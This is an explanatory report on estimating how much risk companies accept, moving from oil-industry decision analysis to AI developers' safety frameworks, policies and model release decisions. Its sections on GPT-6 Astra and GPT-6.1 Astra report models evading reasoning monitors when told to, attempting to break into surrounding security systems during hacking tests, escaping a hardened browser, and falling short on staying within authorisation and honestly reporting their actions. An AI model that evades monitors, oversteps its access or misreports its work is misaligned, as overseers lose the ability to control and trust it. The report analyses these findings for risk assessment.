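One way to estimate *R* is to ask executives which risky investments they would make. In a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson also reprint, Carl Spetzler interviewed 36 executives of a company, its name disguised, that earned about $100 million a year after tax. Each executive considered 40 hypothetical investments, half costing $3 million and half $50 million, that would either succeed or fail. Spetzler lowered the chance of success until the executive would no longer invest, and used a disc with red and green sectors to help the executives picture the probabilities.

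The executives had worked in the same organisation for years, but they disagreed widely about how much risk to accept. None accepted an investment that would lose money on average. One of the $50 million investments would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million. A risk-neutral executive would take it at a 45% chance of success, but at least one executive wanted 95%. Under exponential utility, that answer implies an *R* of about $8 million, while an answer of 50% would imply about $150 million.

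Spetzler asked executives what the company ought to do, not what they did in practice, so his results are closer to stated policy than to revealed preference. The answers were also a little unstable. Some executives thought their first few answers were worthless, and many became more relaxed about small gambles after considering a very large one. The company's top policy makers later negotiated a single compromise curve, for trial purposes, over two sessions. There may have been no corporate attitude to risk before they met.

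Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, looked for a link between a company's risk tolerance, *R*, and its finances. Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, gives the data for three companies in the oil and chemical industry. Their *R* was $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, and the book value of their equity (the owners' stake as recorded in the accounts) was $1 billion, $6.5 billion and $12 billion. *R* was about one-sixth of equity at each company. Howard's associates added a second rule, which sets *R* at one-fifth of the company's stock market value.

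Both rules fitted in the mid-1970s, when these companies' shares were worth less than their book value, but they now give different values of *R*. Bickel applied them to ExxonMobil's 2005 figures and got $18.5 billion from book value and $70.4 billion from market value. A third rule, which other analysts proposed for exploration units, sets *R* at a quarter of the annual exploration budget and gives $241 million. The company would drill the well in the example at any of these values. If both the gain and the loss were a hundred times larger, drilling would require an *R* of at least about $7 billion, so the company would decline only under the third rule.

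### Inferring *R* from oil exploration

Walls and Dyer (1996), in *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance*, estimated an "implied" utility function for petroleum companies from how they invested. *Ex ante risk propensity and firm performances*, a dissertation on the same industry, justifies this approach by pointing out that managers face risk before they know the outcome, but empirical studies have generally measured risk afterwards.

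Walls later applied the approach to the 50 largest US oil companies over the years 1983 to 2002. He used their annual filings, which report exploration budgets, numbers of wells, success rates and additions to reserves, to reconstruct the typical project that each company had chosen. He then treated what the company spent on exploration as its certainty equivalent for those projects. If a gamble has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its certainty equivalent *C* is roughly *μ* − *σ*²/2*R*, which gives

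$$R \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\mu - C)}.$$

This approximation is accurate only when the gamble is small compared with *R*. For the example well, with *C* at zero, it gives an *R* of about $95 million instead of $71.5 million. Drilling more wells of the same kind doesn't correct the error, because the mean, the variance and the certainty equivalent all grow in proportion to the number of wells.

Using the budget as the certainty equivalent requires a bigger assumption, that the company paid as much as it was willing to pay. If a company pays $5 million for the right to drill the example well, its *R* is at least $117 million. If it would have paid up to $9 million, its *R* is about $200 million. Companies prefer to pay less than their maximum, so the method probably underestimates *R*.

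The estimates of *R* are low, averaging $15.4 million for exploration in the United States and $26 million abroad. A company with an *R* of $15.4 million would turn down the example well but accept a one-fifth share, because taking a fifth of the gains and losses requires only a fifth of the *R*. Chevron's averages were $5 million in the United States and $29 million abroad. Walls warns that the gap between domestic and foreign estimates is partly due to the method, which produces higher estimates for larger and riskier projects, as foreign ones tend to be.

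Larger companies had a larger *R*. Walls and Dyer proposed that *R* rises with size at a decreasing rate, so that a company four times as large might have only twice the *R*, rather than four times as much, as under Howard's rule. To compare companies of different sizes, they divided each company's *R* by the *R* they would expect for its size. This risk tolerance ratio was 0.65 for Chevron and 2.93 for Conoco in 2000, which means Conoco was more tolerant of risk for its size.

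In Walls's data, bolder companies earned higher returns. Those with a ratio above 2.5 earned an average of 8.2% on their exploration and production assets, those in between earned just under 5%, and those at 0.5 or below earned 2.5%. Walls suggests that the last group lost returns by being too cautious. That may be right, but a company that has just had good years can also take more risks, and one that gambled heavily and lost may have dropped out of the top 50. The estimates of *R* also used reported reserves and success rates, so luck in drilling could have affected both the ratios and the returns.

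The method also works only if managers knew the odds. Drilling is a favourable case, because companies drill many wells and can count how often they find oil. But E. C. Capen, an oil company analyst whose 1976 paper is in the Howard and Matheson collection, found that people in the industry were badly overconfident. He asked more than 1,200 of them at meetings of a petroleum engineers' society to put ranges around the answers to ten factual questions. He asked most groups for ranges they were 90% or 98% sure of, and others for much narrower ones. About 68% of the true answers fell outside the ranges, whichever kind he asked for.

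This kind of overconfidence raises the estimate of *R*. If wells like the one in the example succeed 25% of the time, an analyst who sees a company drill one will conclude that its *R* is above $110 million. But if the company believed the chance was 30%, its decision shows only that its *R* is above $71.5 million.

### Whose caution it is

Large companies have no obvious reason to be cautious. A shareholder with a personal *R* of $50,000 who owns a millionth of a company gets a millionth of each gain or loss, so they would want the company to act as if its *R* were $50 billion. In *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Smith (2004) used this kind of reasoning to argue that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should have a far larger *R* than decision analysts usually suggest.

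Bickel looked for costs that might still justify the caution. Bankruptcy and the expense of raising outside money explained little of it. Managers' interests explained more, because executives often have much of their wealth in the company and can't spread a career over many employers. In *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, Walls cites research suggesting that lower-level managers are typically more cautious than those at the top. A low *R* may therefore measure how much budget holders fear for their own positions.

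### Losses that fall on other people

These calculations count harm to people outside the company only if the company has to pay for it. In Smith's model, the possible outcomes of a gamble are the amounts left for shareholders after the company has paid its staff, taxes and lenders. Smith explicitly leaves other groups out of the company's objectives because managers owe their fiduciary duty to shareholders.

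Suppose an AI company has $6 billion of equity and follows Howard's rule, so its *R* is $1 billion. It can gain $1 billion by releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe costing the world $10 trillion. Limited liability means its owners can lose at most their $6 billion. The company will release the model if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.16%. This is very cautious by financial standards, since a risk-neutral company would accept a chance of up to about 14%. But a 0.16% chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of about $16 billion, which is 16 times the company's gain and falls almost entirely on other people.

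If the company expected to pay only $2 billion in damages, it would accept a 9% chance. Its *R* would still be $1 billion, so an analyst who studied its investments would judge it just as cautious. The company's financial caution protects outsiders only to the extent that its own money is at stake.

Putting the whole $10 trillion into the formula doesn't fix this. With an *R* of $1 billion, the company would then refuse any release unless its chance of catastrophe was practically zero (the limit has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point). No company behaves like that, and an exponential curve fitted to ordinary investments is no guide to losses ten thousand times larger than *R*.

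Bickel notes that limited liability gives a company in financial trouble a reason to take risky projects at its bondholders' expense, and that bondholders protect themselves with contracts restricting what the company may do. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt have signed no contract with the developer, so they lack this protection.

Dividing up an investment can make companies more willing to take risks that endanger other people. If five oil companies each take a fifth of a well, each needs a much smaller *R* to accept the investment, which is sensible because they also divide all the losses. Investors and business partners can divide an AI developer's financial losses in the same way, so a project that was too big a gamble for one company becomes acceptable to all of them, even though the danger to everyone else stays the same.

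Ronald Howard proposed a remedy in a 1980 essay included in Howard and Matheson. He argued that nobody may impose a large risk of death on other people without their consent, and that courts should be able to forbid risks above a limit set by society's experience. Someone could avoid the injunction only by showing that they had insurance to pay the damages. Like the compulsory insurance Lederberg wanted, this rule would make a company count outsiders' losses, whatever its *R*. Presumably no insurer could cover $10 trillion, so for the worst catastrophes the rule would amount to a ban.

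### Comparing a company's own projects

Estimates of *R* are more useful for checking whether a company treats its projects alike. Walls (1990), in *Software Uses Risk Attitude in Prospect Appraisal*, recommended judging every oil venture at the same level of risk aversion to keep such decisions consistent. Suppose an AI company declines an even chance of winning $4 billion or losing $2 billion on one data centre, then accepts an even chance of winning $10 billion or losing $5 billion on another. The refusal implies an *R* below about $4 billion, and the acceptance implies an *R* above about $10 billion. Different people may have made the two decisions, or the second project may have had a benefit missing from the figures, such as keeping ahead of a rival. The board, or an outside analyst with the figures, can use the mismatch to choose which decisions to ask about.

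The same check could compare the company's own losses with other people's. A company with an *R* of $1 billion should pay up to $62 million to remove a 1% chance of a fire that would destroy $2 billion of its equipment. Suppose it pays $60 million to do so, but refuses to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing outsiders $2 billion. The refusal implies that it counts the accident as a loss of less than about $700 million, roughly a third of the harm. Risk tolerance can't explain the difference, because *R* is the same in both cases, but the company's beliefs about the two risks could.

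## Written statements on acceptable risk by AI developers and governments

An observer can learn little from a company's investments about how much harm to other people it will risk, but might learn more from what it has written on the subject. Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Governments have started to build laws around these frameworks. If a framework stated the highest probability of catastrophe that its developer would accept, observers would not need to infer that figure from the developer's decisions.

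### What twelve safety frameworks disclose

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve did. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

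Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These totals are a poor guide to risk tolerance, because the criteria on setting a tolerance carry less than 9% of the weight. On those criteria, Anthropic scored only 7%, while Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the other eight companies below 10%.

Even Meta earned its 22% mostly by describing harms in words. The researchers asked whether each developer described the harm it would not tolerate, whether it attached a probability to that harm, and whether it expressed both the harm's size and its probability as numbers. Meta scored 75% on the first question for listing outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams, and 10% on the second for saying it hoped others would work on quantifying risks and benefits. All twelve companies, including Meta, scored 0% on the third.

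Two developers did say how large a harm they had in mind. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such an event would have to be before the company would stop. The twelve developers disclosed almost nothing about how they would choose a limit. Eleven scored 0% for consulting the public or regulators about the limit, and all twelve scored 0% for justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

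These scores measure what companies have published, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice. xAI promised to share its test results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. According to the SaferAI researchers, Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published a month later, left those limits out. The release is better evidence of xAI's tolerance than either version of the framework, because it shows that the draft limits did not stop the company. xAI may have decided that the limits were too low, but it did not explain the change.

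### Reading a tolerance into a capability threshold

When a framework states no explicit risk tolerance, the SaferAI researchers look for an implicit one in its capability thresholds. Amazon's framework, for example, refers only to "severe public safety risks", but it also sets a threshold for AI that would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The researchers count this threshold as Amazon's implicit tolerance for the risk from such weapons.

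The reasoning is partly right, because if Amazon adds safeguards only when a model crosses the threshold, it accepts whatever risk a model just below the threshold poses without them. An observer could also use thresholds to compare companies, since a company that adds the same safeguards at a lower level of capability is probably more cautious.

But the threshold doesn't show how much risk Amazon accepts. Suppose a model just below it is on sale for a year. If ten people try to make a weapon with its help and each has a 0.01% chance of success, the probability of an attack is about 0.1%. If a hundred people try and each has a 0.1% chance, it is almost 10%. The model is below the threshold in both cases, because it doesn't help non-experts "reliably". The possible harm varies even more, since the same threshold covers a nerve agent that might kill a dozen people and an engineered virus that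 might kill millions. Amazon's wording could therefore allow an average of about 0.01 deaths a year or 100,000.

Above the threshold, Amazon's tolerance depends on how well its safeguards have to work. In the framework of Campos and colleagues, an observer could calculate the tolerance from the danger of the unprotected model and the strength of the safeguards, but the observer has neither number. No developer scored above 10% for giving a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

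Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and wrote that it did not associate them with explicit criteria for accepting risk. A capability threshold can simply mark the point at which a developer starts to look more carefully.

Changes to a threshold are also hard to interpret. In February 2025, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of crossing its threshold for automated research. In September it replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Under the new wording, the company could wait for a larger speed-up but doesn't have to, so an observer can't tell whether its tolerance has risen.

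### Limits that depend on competitors

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The six companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, although Microsoft's and Amazon's wording was vague.

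OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, is one of the more detailed. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that the reduction does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to acknowledge the reduction publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer.

That last promise may not limit risk much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51% and still be more protective, but the share of attempts that succeed on its model would rise from 1% to 49%. Almost everything would then depend on how "meaningfully" is defined, which Williams and colleagues point out companies would have to establish.

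The argument for letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker is that strict safeguards on one model may protect almost nobody if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But to use this argument honestly, a company has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Capability is hard to judge even for a company's own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A competitor's safeguards are hard to assess because companies keep some of them confidential.

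Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. Harm from bad mental health advice, for example, grows with the number of users, so a popular product that relaxes its safeguards adds to the harm even if a less popular one has already done so. Williams and colleagues add that someone might combine two models with different strengths to do more damage than they could with either one alone.

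European transport regulators also use a relative standard. Under their GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which tends to keep risk level or reduce it. A clause like OpenAI's instead lets a company compare itself with whichever capable developer is least careful. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

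The clauses make a developer's risk tolerance much harder to infer. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards after a competitor's release, it might be willing to take more risk than before, or it might have the same tolerance for marginal risk but think the release had raised the baseline. The public acknowledgement it has promised would help distinguish these cases.

Specialists disagree about when Google DeepMind adopted a clause allowing comparisons with competitors. The SaferAI researchers write that the September 2025 framework has such a clause and that the February version did not. Williams and colleagues write that the idea first appeared in February and that the company removed the main sentence in September but left some references to it. If careful readers can't agree on whether a limit depends on competitors, it is unlikely that anyone could work out a figure for acceptable risk from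 it.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". It gave no number for "acceptable", but the commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet that standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment.

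Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to the world depends on every developer, and that if one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats this reasoning and adds that the situation has not yet arisen. It also says the old policy applied whatever other developers did. That isn't quite accurate, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

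The new policy lists what Anthropic will do itself alongside what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". The difference between the two is unusually good evidence of Anthropic's tolerance for risk. One row of the policy's table covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic thinks developers of such systems would probably need security at roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing a model. But it commits itself only to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ones and extending them to more uses.

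Anthropic has said in advance that it may continue with less protection than it believes the industry needs. If it did so, an observer could conclude that it tolerated more than a "reliably low" risk to the world when competitors were also less careful. The observer could not conclude the same about the risk that Anthropic itself added, which Anthropic might still consider small. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost.

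Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its commitment to pause and followed through, but in its view it would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the footnote, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, though they think the change makes it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

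Anthropic's old commitment would have been hard to use as evidence of its risk tolerance anyway. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A record without pauses could have meant that its models were safe or that it had interpreted its tests generously. Under the new policy, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve any risk report that relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If Anthropic disclosed these approvals, observers would know which decisions depended on what competitors were doing.

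### Overconfidence or high tolerance

The lack of numbers may also be evidence of what developers believe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this about five frameworks from 2023 to March 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, but the views are their own.

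Under these frameworks, a developer lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for each one and prepares safeguards. This keeps the total risk low only if the developer is unlikely to have overlooked a danger, missed a capability in testing or relied on safeguards that don't work. None of the five frameworks gives a probability for any of these failures or specifies how much risk the developer would accept after taking every precaution. Collman and colleagues conclude that the companies are acting as if these risks were negligible, without having shown that they are.

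Suppose a developer has reduced the combined risk from the dangers on its list to 0.1%, but the dangers it hasn't thought of carry a 2% risk. The total is then about 2.1%, and cutting the listed risk to a tenth would lower the total only to about 2.01%. Collman and colleagues argue that even a rough estimate of the risk from unlisted dangers would be useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different decision from a 0.2% chance.

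They object in particular to Anthropic's treatment of extremely persuasive AI. Anthropic recognised the danger but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. An estimate that the risk was below some small figure would have been a reason to leave it out, but a lack of understanding is, if anything, a reason for more caution.

Collman and colleagues found one statement of acceptable risk, in OpenAI's framework of December 2023. OpenAI would deploy only models it rated "medium" or lower after mitigation, but would continue developing models it rated "high". Collman and colleagues consider this far too permissive, since "high" included the ability to help anyone with basic training create a weapon of mass destruction.

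The best reply is that a missing number doesn't necessarily indicate confidence. A developer could be very unsure about the danger and still go ahead because it thinks others would build the same systems, or that its own participation makes a catastrophe less likely. Collman and colleagues allow for the second reason in a footnote. Anthropic's current policy fits this reply fairly well, because the company admits in it that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. Anthropic has also started to publish verbal ratings of its overall risk, which the 2025 framework did not require.

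But this reply makes developers seem less overconfident only by making them seem more tolerant of risk. A company that knows its estimates are poor and releases a model anyway accepts the possibility that the risk is large. The frameworks alone can't show whether low estimates or a high tolerance is the right explanation.

Another objection is that critics would attack any figure a company published. Collman and colleagues reply that this is the purpose of publishing one. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. NASA has more experience with rockets than anyone has with advanced AI, so an AI developer's estimates would be much worse. But outsiders could see which assumptions they disagreed with.

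### What the law says, and what silence can show

Recent laws define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion and banned the release of models that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

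A severity definition determines which dangers a developer must address. It doesn't permit an accident that kills 49 people, because other laws still apply, and it doesn't establish whether a 1% chance of killing 60 people is too high. British nuclear regulation, by contrast, sets the yearly probability of death above which a risk is unacceptable.

Definitions of catastrophe also differ widely. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document. If Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe "very low" under its own definition, that statement would not cover an incident that killed 60 people.

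The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to requiring a risk tolerance. Developers that sign it commit to setting criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But they write the criteria themselves, and the criteria must define levels of risk by what a model can do, while estimates of the risk itself are optional. A developer can therefore comply by setting another capability threshold. Williams and colleagues also find it unclear whether the EU's rules let companies judge safety risks relative to competitors.

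SB 53 similarly relies on limits that companies choose. It requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Violations of a precise framework are easier to prove, so the law gives companies some reason to stay vague. The fine is also too small to have much effect on a release worth $10 billion.

Inferring from these gaps that governments accept the remaining risk requires evidence that they considered it and could have reduced it. The EPA had estimates of both the risk and the cost when it left elemental phosphorus plants unregulated in 1984, so its inaction was a choice. A legislature that has never voted on AI risk may be willing to accept it, but its members may also doubt that the risk exists, disagree about the remedy or be occupied with other issues.

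A vote would be better evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Congress saw an official estimate of the risk and then rejected the ban, an observer could infer that most members who voted preferred that risk to the downsides of a ban, assuming they believed the estimate. The observer would learn much less if the proposal never reached a vote.

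### When people who build AI give a probability

In September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers give numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe, although not in official policies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post with more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

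Other well-known people have given similar figures, although not always for the same outcome:

| Person | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Over 10% | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction caused by AI | 10–20% | Not given |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Human extinction caused by AI | Up to 20% | Not given |
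| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Not given |

When a developer estimates a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and builds it anyway, this doesn't show that the developer accepts a 10% risk, because the estimate doesn't measure the risk from its own decision to build. Many people nevertheless draw that conclusion. Their revealed-preference argument seems to have the probability estimate that arguments based on releases usually lack.

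The 10% figure covers a decade, so it can't be applied directly to a single release. If 40 equally dangerous releases made up the whole risk, each would carry a risk of about 0.26%. The risk is probably not spread so evenly, since people who worry about extinction mostly expect it to come from future systems. The first 39 releases might carry 0.01% each and the last one nearly 10%. In that case, a company that had made only the early releases would not yet have accepted anything close to 10%, and its decision about the last one would show far more about its tolerance.

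A company that approves 40 releases with a 0.26% risk each has accepted a total risk of about 10%, even if its board would have refused that risk in a single vote.

Some estimates also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without better alignment methods. Someone who thinks this could still expect the methods to improve in time. To infer a risk tolerance, an observer needs the probability of disaster given a certain decision, and can infer it only for people who go on to make that decision.

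The person who gives the estimate is often not the one who decides. Axios reports Hubinger's figure as his own view, not as an estimate that Anthropic used for a release. His behaviour most directly shows that he chose to keep working there. Coxon chose to leave, although the two seem to agree about the danger. They may tolerate similar levels of risk but disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company. Amodei's figure is closer to the company's own, but it refers to things going "really, really badly", which could happen without human extinction.

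The estimates may not be sincere or precise either. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. In a formal risk report, a company has the opposite incentive, to understate the danger. Axios adds that inside AI companies, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If someone says 10% to mean "I have no idea, but it isn't negligible," the number is not a careful estimate that an observer can put into a formula.

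The most important difference is between total and marginal risk. Hubinger's 10% covers the actions of every developer, and Anthropic can change only part of it. If the figure would be 9.8% without Anthropic, the company adds 0.2 percentage points. If it would be 11% because less careful developers would take the lead, Anthropic reduces the risk by existing, and its decision to continue is not evidence of how much danger it would accept for profit. Anthropic's new policy relies on this kind of argument. Several companies can each believe that they reduce the risk, but they may not all be right.

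Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Boeing could avoid that danger by not building the aircraft, so its total and marginal risk would be nearly the same. An AI company can't remove all the risk from AI by stopping its own work, so the comparison exaggerates what the company's 10% estimate shows about its risk tolerance. But the comparison also understates the problem of consent, because people can't opt out of human extinction the way passengers can refuse to board an aircraft.

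Correcting the inference still leaves a serious risk to explain. Even 0.01 percentage points of added extinction risk would mean about 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. A developer that relies on the difference between total and marginal risk should therefore state its estimate of the probability of catastrophe both if it stopped and if it continued. The public figures give only a rough probability for the case in which it continues.

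## AI models released, restricted and withheld

AI developers also rate the risks of individual models shortly before deciding whether to release them. Such a rating is closer to the *p* in the break-even formula than an employee's estimate of the chance of human extinction is, because it concerns a decision the company is about to make. To use the decision as evidence, an observer has to record what the developer believed about the risk, which options it had, what it stood to gain from each, and which one it chose.

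Inferring a company's risk tolerance from a decision requires knowing what the company believed before it decided. OpenAI's view of its model Astra, for example, changed in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI was uncertain whether the model had critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it firmly concluded that the model did (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Companies also edit documents after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Six days later, it expanded the section on alignment tests to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The first version is therefore the one that shows what OpenAI had acknowledged at release.

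Besides releasing or withholding a model, a developer can usually restrict the riskiest functions to selected customers, add safeguards, or use the model only inside the company. As with a delay, choosing a safer option implies that *L*, the weight the developer puts on the catastrophe, is at least roughly the benefit it gives up divided by the reduction in risk.

Suppose a developer believes a full release carries a 0.3% risk of catastrophe and a restricted release 0.05%, and that the full release would earn $12 billion and the restricted one $10 billion. If it restricts the model, it gives up $2 billion to reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, so the loss it assigns to a catastrophe, *L*, is about $800 billion or more. It also prefers the restricted release to no release, so *L* is at most about $20 trillion. A restricted release can therefore bound *L* on both sides, whereas an ordinary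 release gives only the upper limit.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In one test, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

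The "Critical" label describes what the model can do, not the risk OpenAI accepted by releasing it. OpenAI believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The release shows that OpenAI's risk tolerance was at least as high as its own estimate of the remaining risk, but *Path to Astra* gives no number for that risk.

The test results don't provide one either. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is much better at hacking. If each success with Astra did ten times as much damage, the expected harm from the same attempts would roughly double. OpenAI notes in the system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so low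 scores for those models were expected.

OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. As in the invented example, this choice bounds its risk tolerance from both sides. OpenAI thought the restricted version was worth its remaining risk, but that opening the advanced functions to everyone was not worth the extra risk. The second bound assumes that OpenAI limited access because of concerns about misuse rather than, say, a lack of computing power. This assumption seems safe, since OpenAI gave misuse as the reason in advance and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI also expected to loosen those safeguards, so the bound applies only to the ones it had in September.

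The release carried another risk that limiting access to cyber functions did little to reduce. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI knew this safeguard had become less reliable when it released the model, and it relied partly on tests of how Astra behaved when nobody told it to misbehave.

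In one evaluation, researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and watched for attempts to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring if it comes from a large number of tests, but even a model that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. OpenAI may therefore have accepted a rate of misbehaviour that its tests could not detect, rather than one it had measured.

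### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up some benefit by withholding the model, which was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

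OpenAI's risk tolerance lies between the risks of the two Astra models only if both risks belong on one scale. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating was for hacking, while GPT-6.1 failed on obedience and honesty. A company could tolerate a 0.1% risk of one kind of catastrophe and refuse a 0.01% risk of another because it thinks the second would be far worse.

The standard of obedience and honesty that OpenAI required in September probably lies somewhere between the two models, because OpenAI had also tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorisation and found it better than its predecessor. But that is a standard for behaviour, much like a capability threshold, and an observer can't turn it into a probability of catastrophe without knowing how often disobedience would lead to one.

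Disobedience and dishonesty also make a model a worse product. A customer who asks an agent to reconcile accounts wants a true report of what it did, even when the worst possible outcome is a wrong invoice. If OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 mainly because customers would have disliked it, the decision puts no bound on how much weight OpenAI gives to a catastrophe.

Even if safety was OpenAI's only reason for withholding GPT-6.1, an observer could easily overestimate what it gave up. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so withholding GPT-6.1 cost it only the value of the improvement. Suppose GPT-6 Astra was worth $10 billion at a believed risk of 0.05%, and GPT-6.1 would have raised the value to $10.5 billion and the risk to 0.1%. OpenAI then gave up $0.5 billion to avoid 0.05 percentage points of risk, which implies an *L* of at least about $1 trillion. An observer who compared GPT-6.1 with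 having no product would calculate a minimum of about $10.5 trillion, making OpenAI look about ten times as cautious as the evidence supports.

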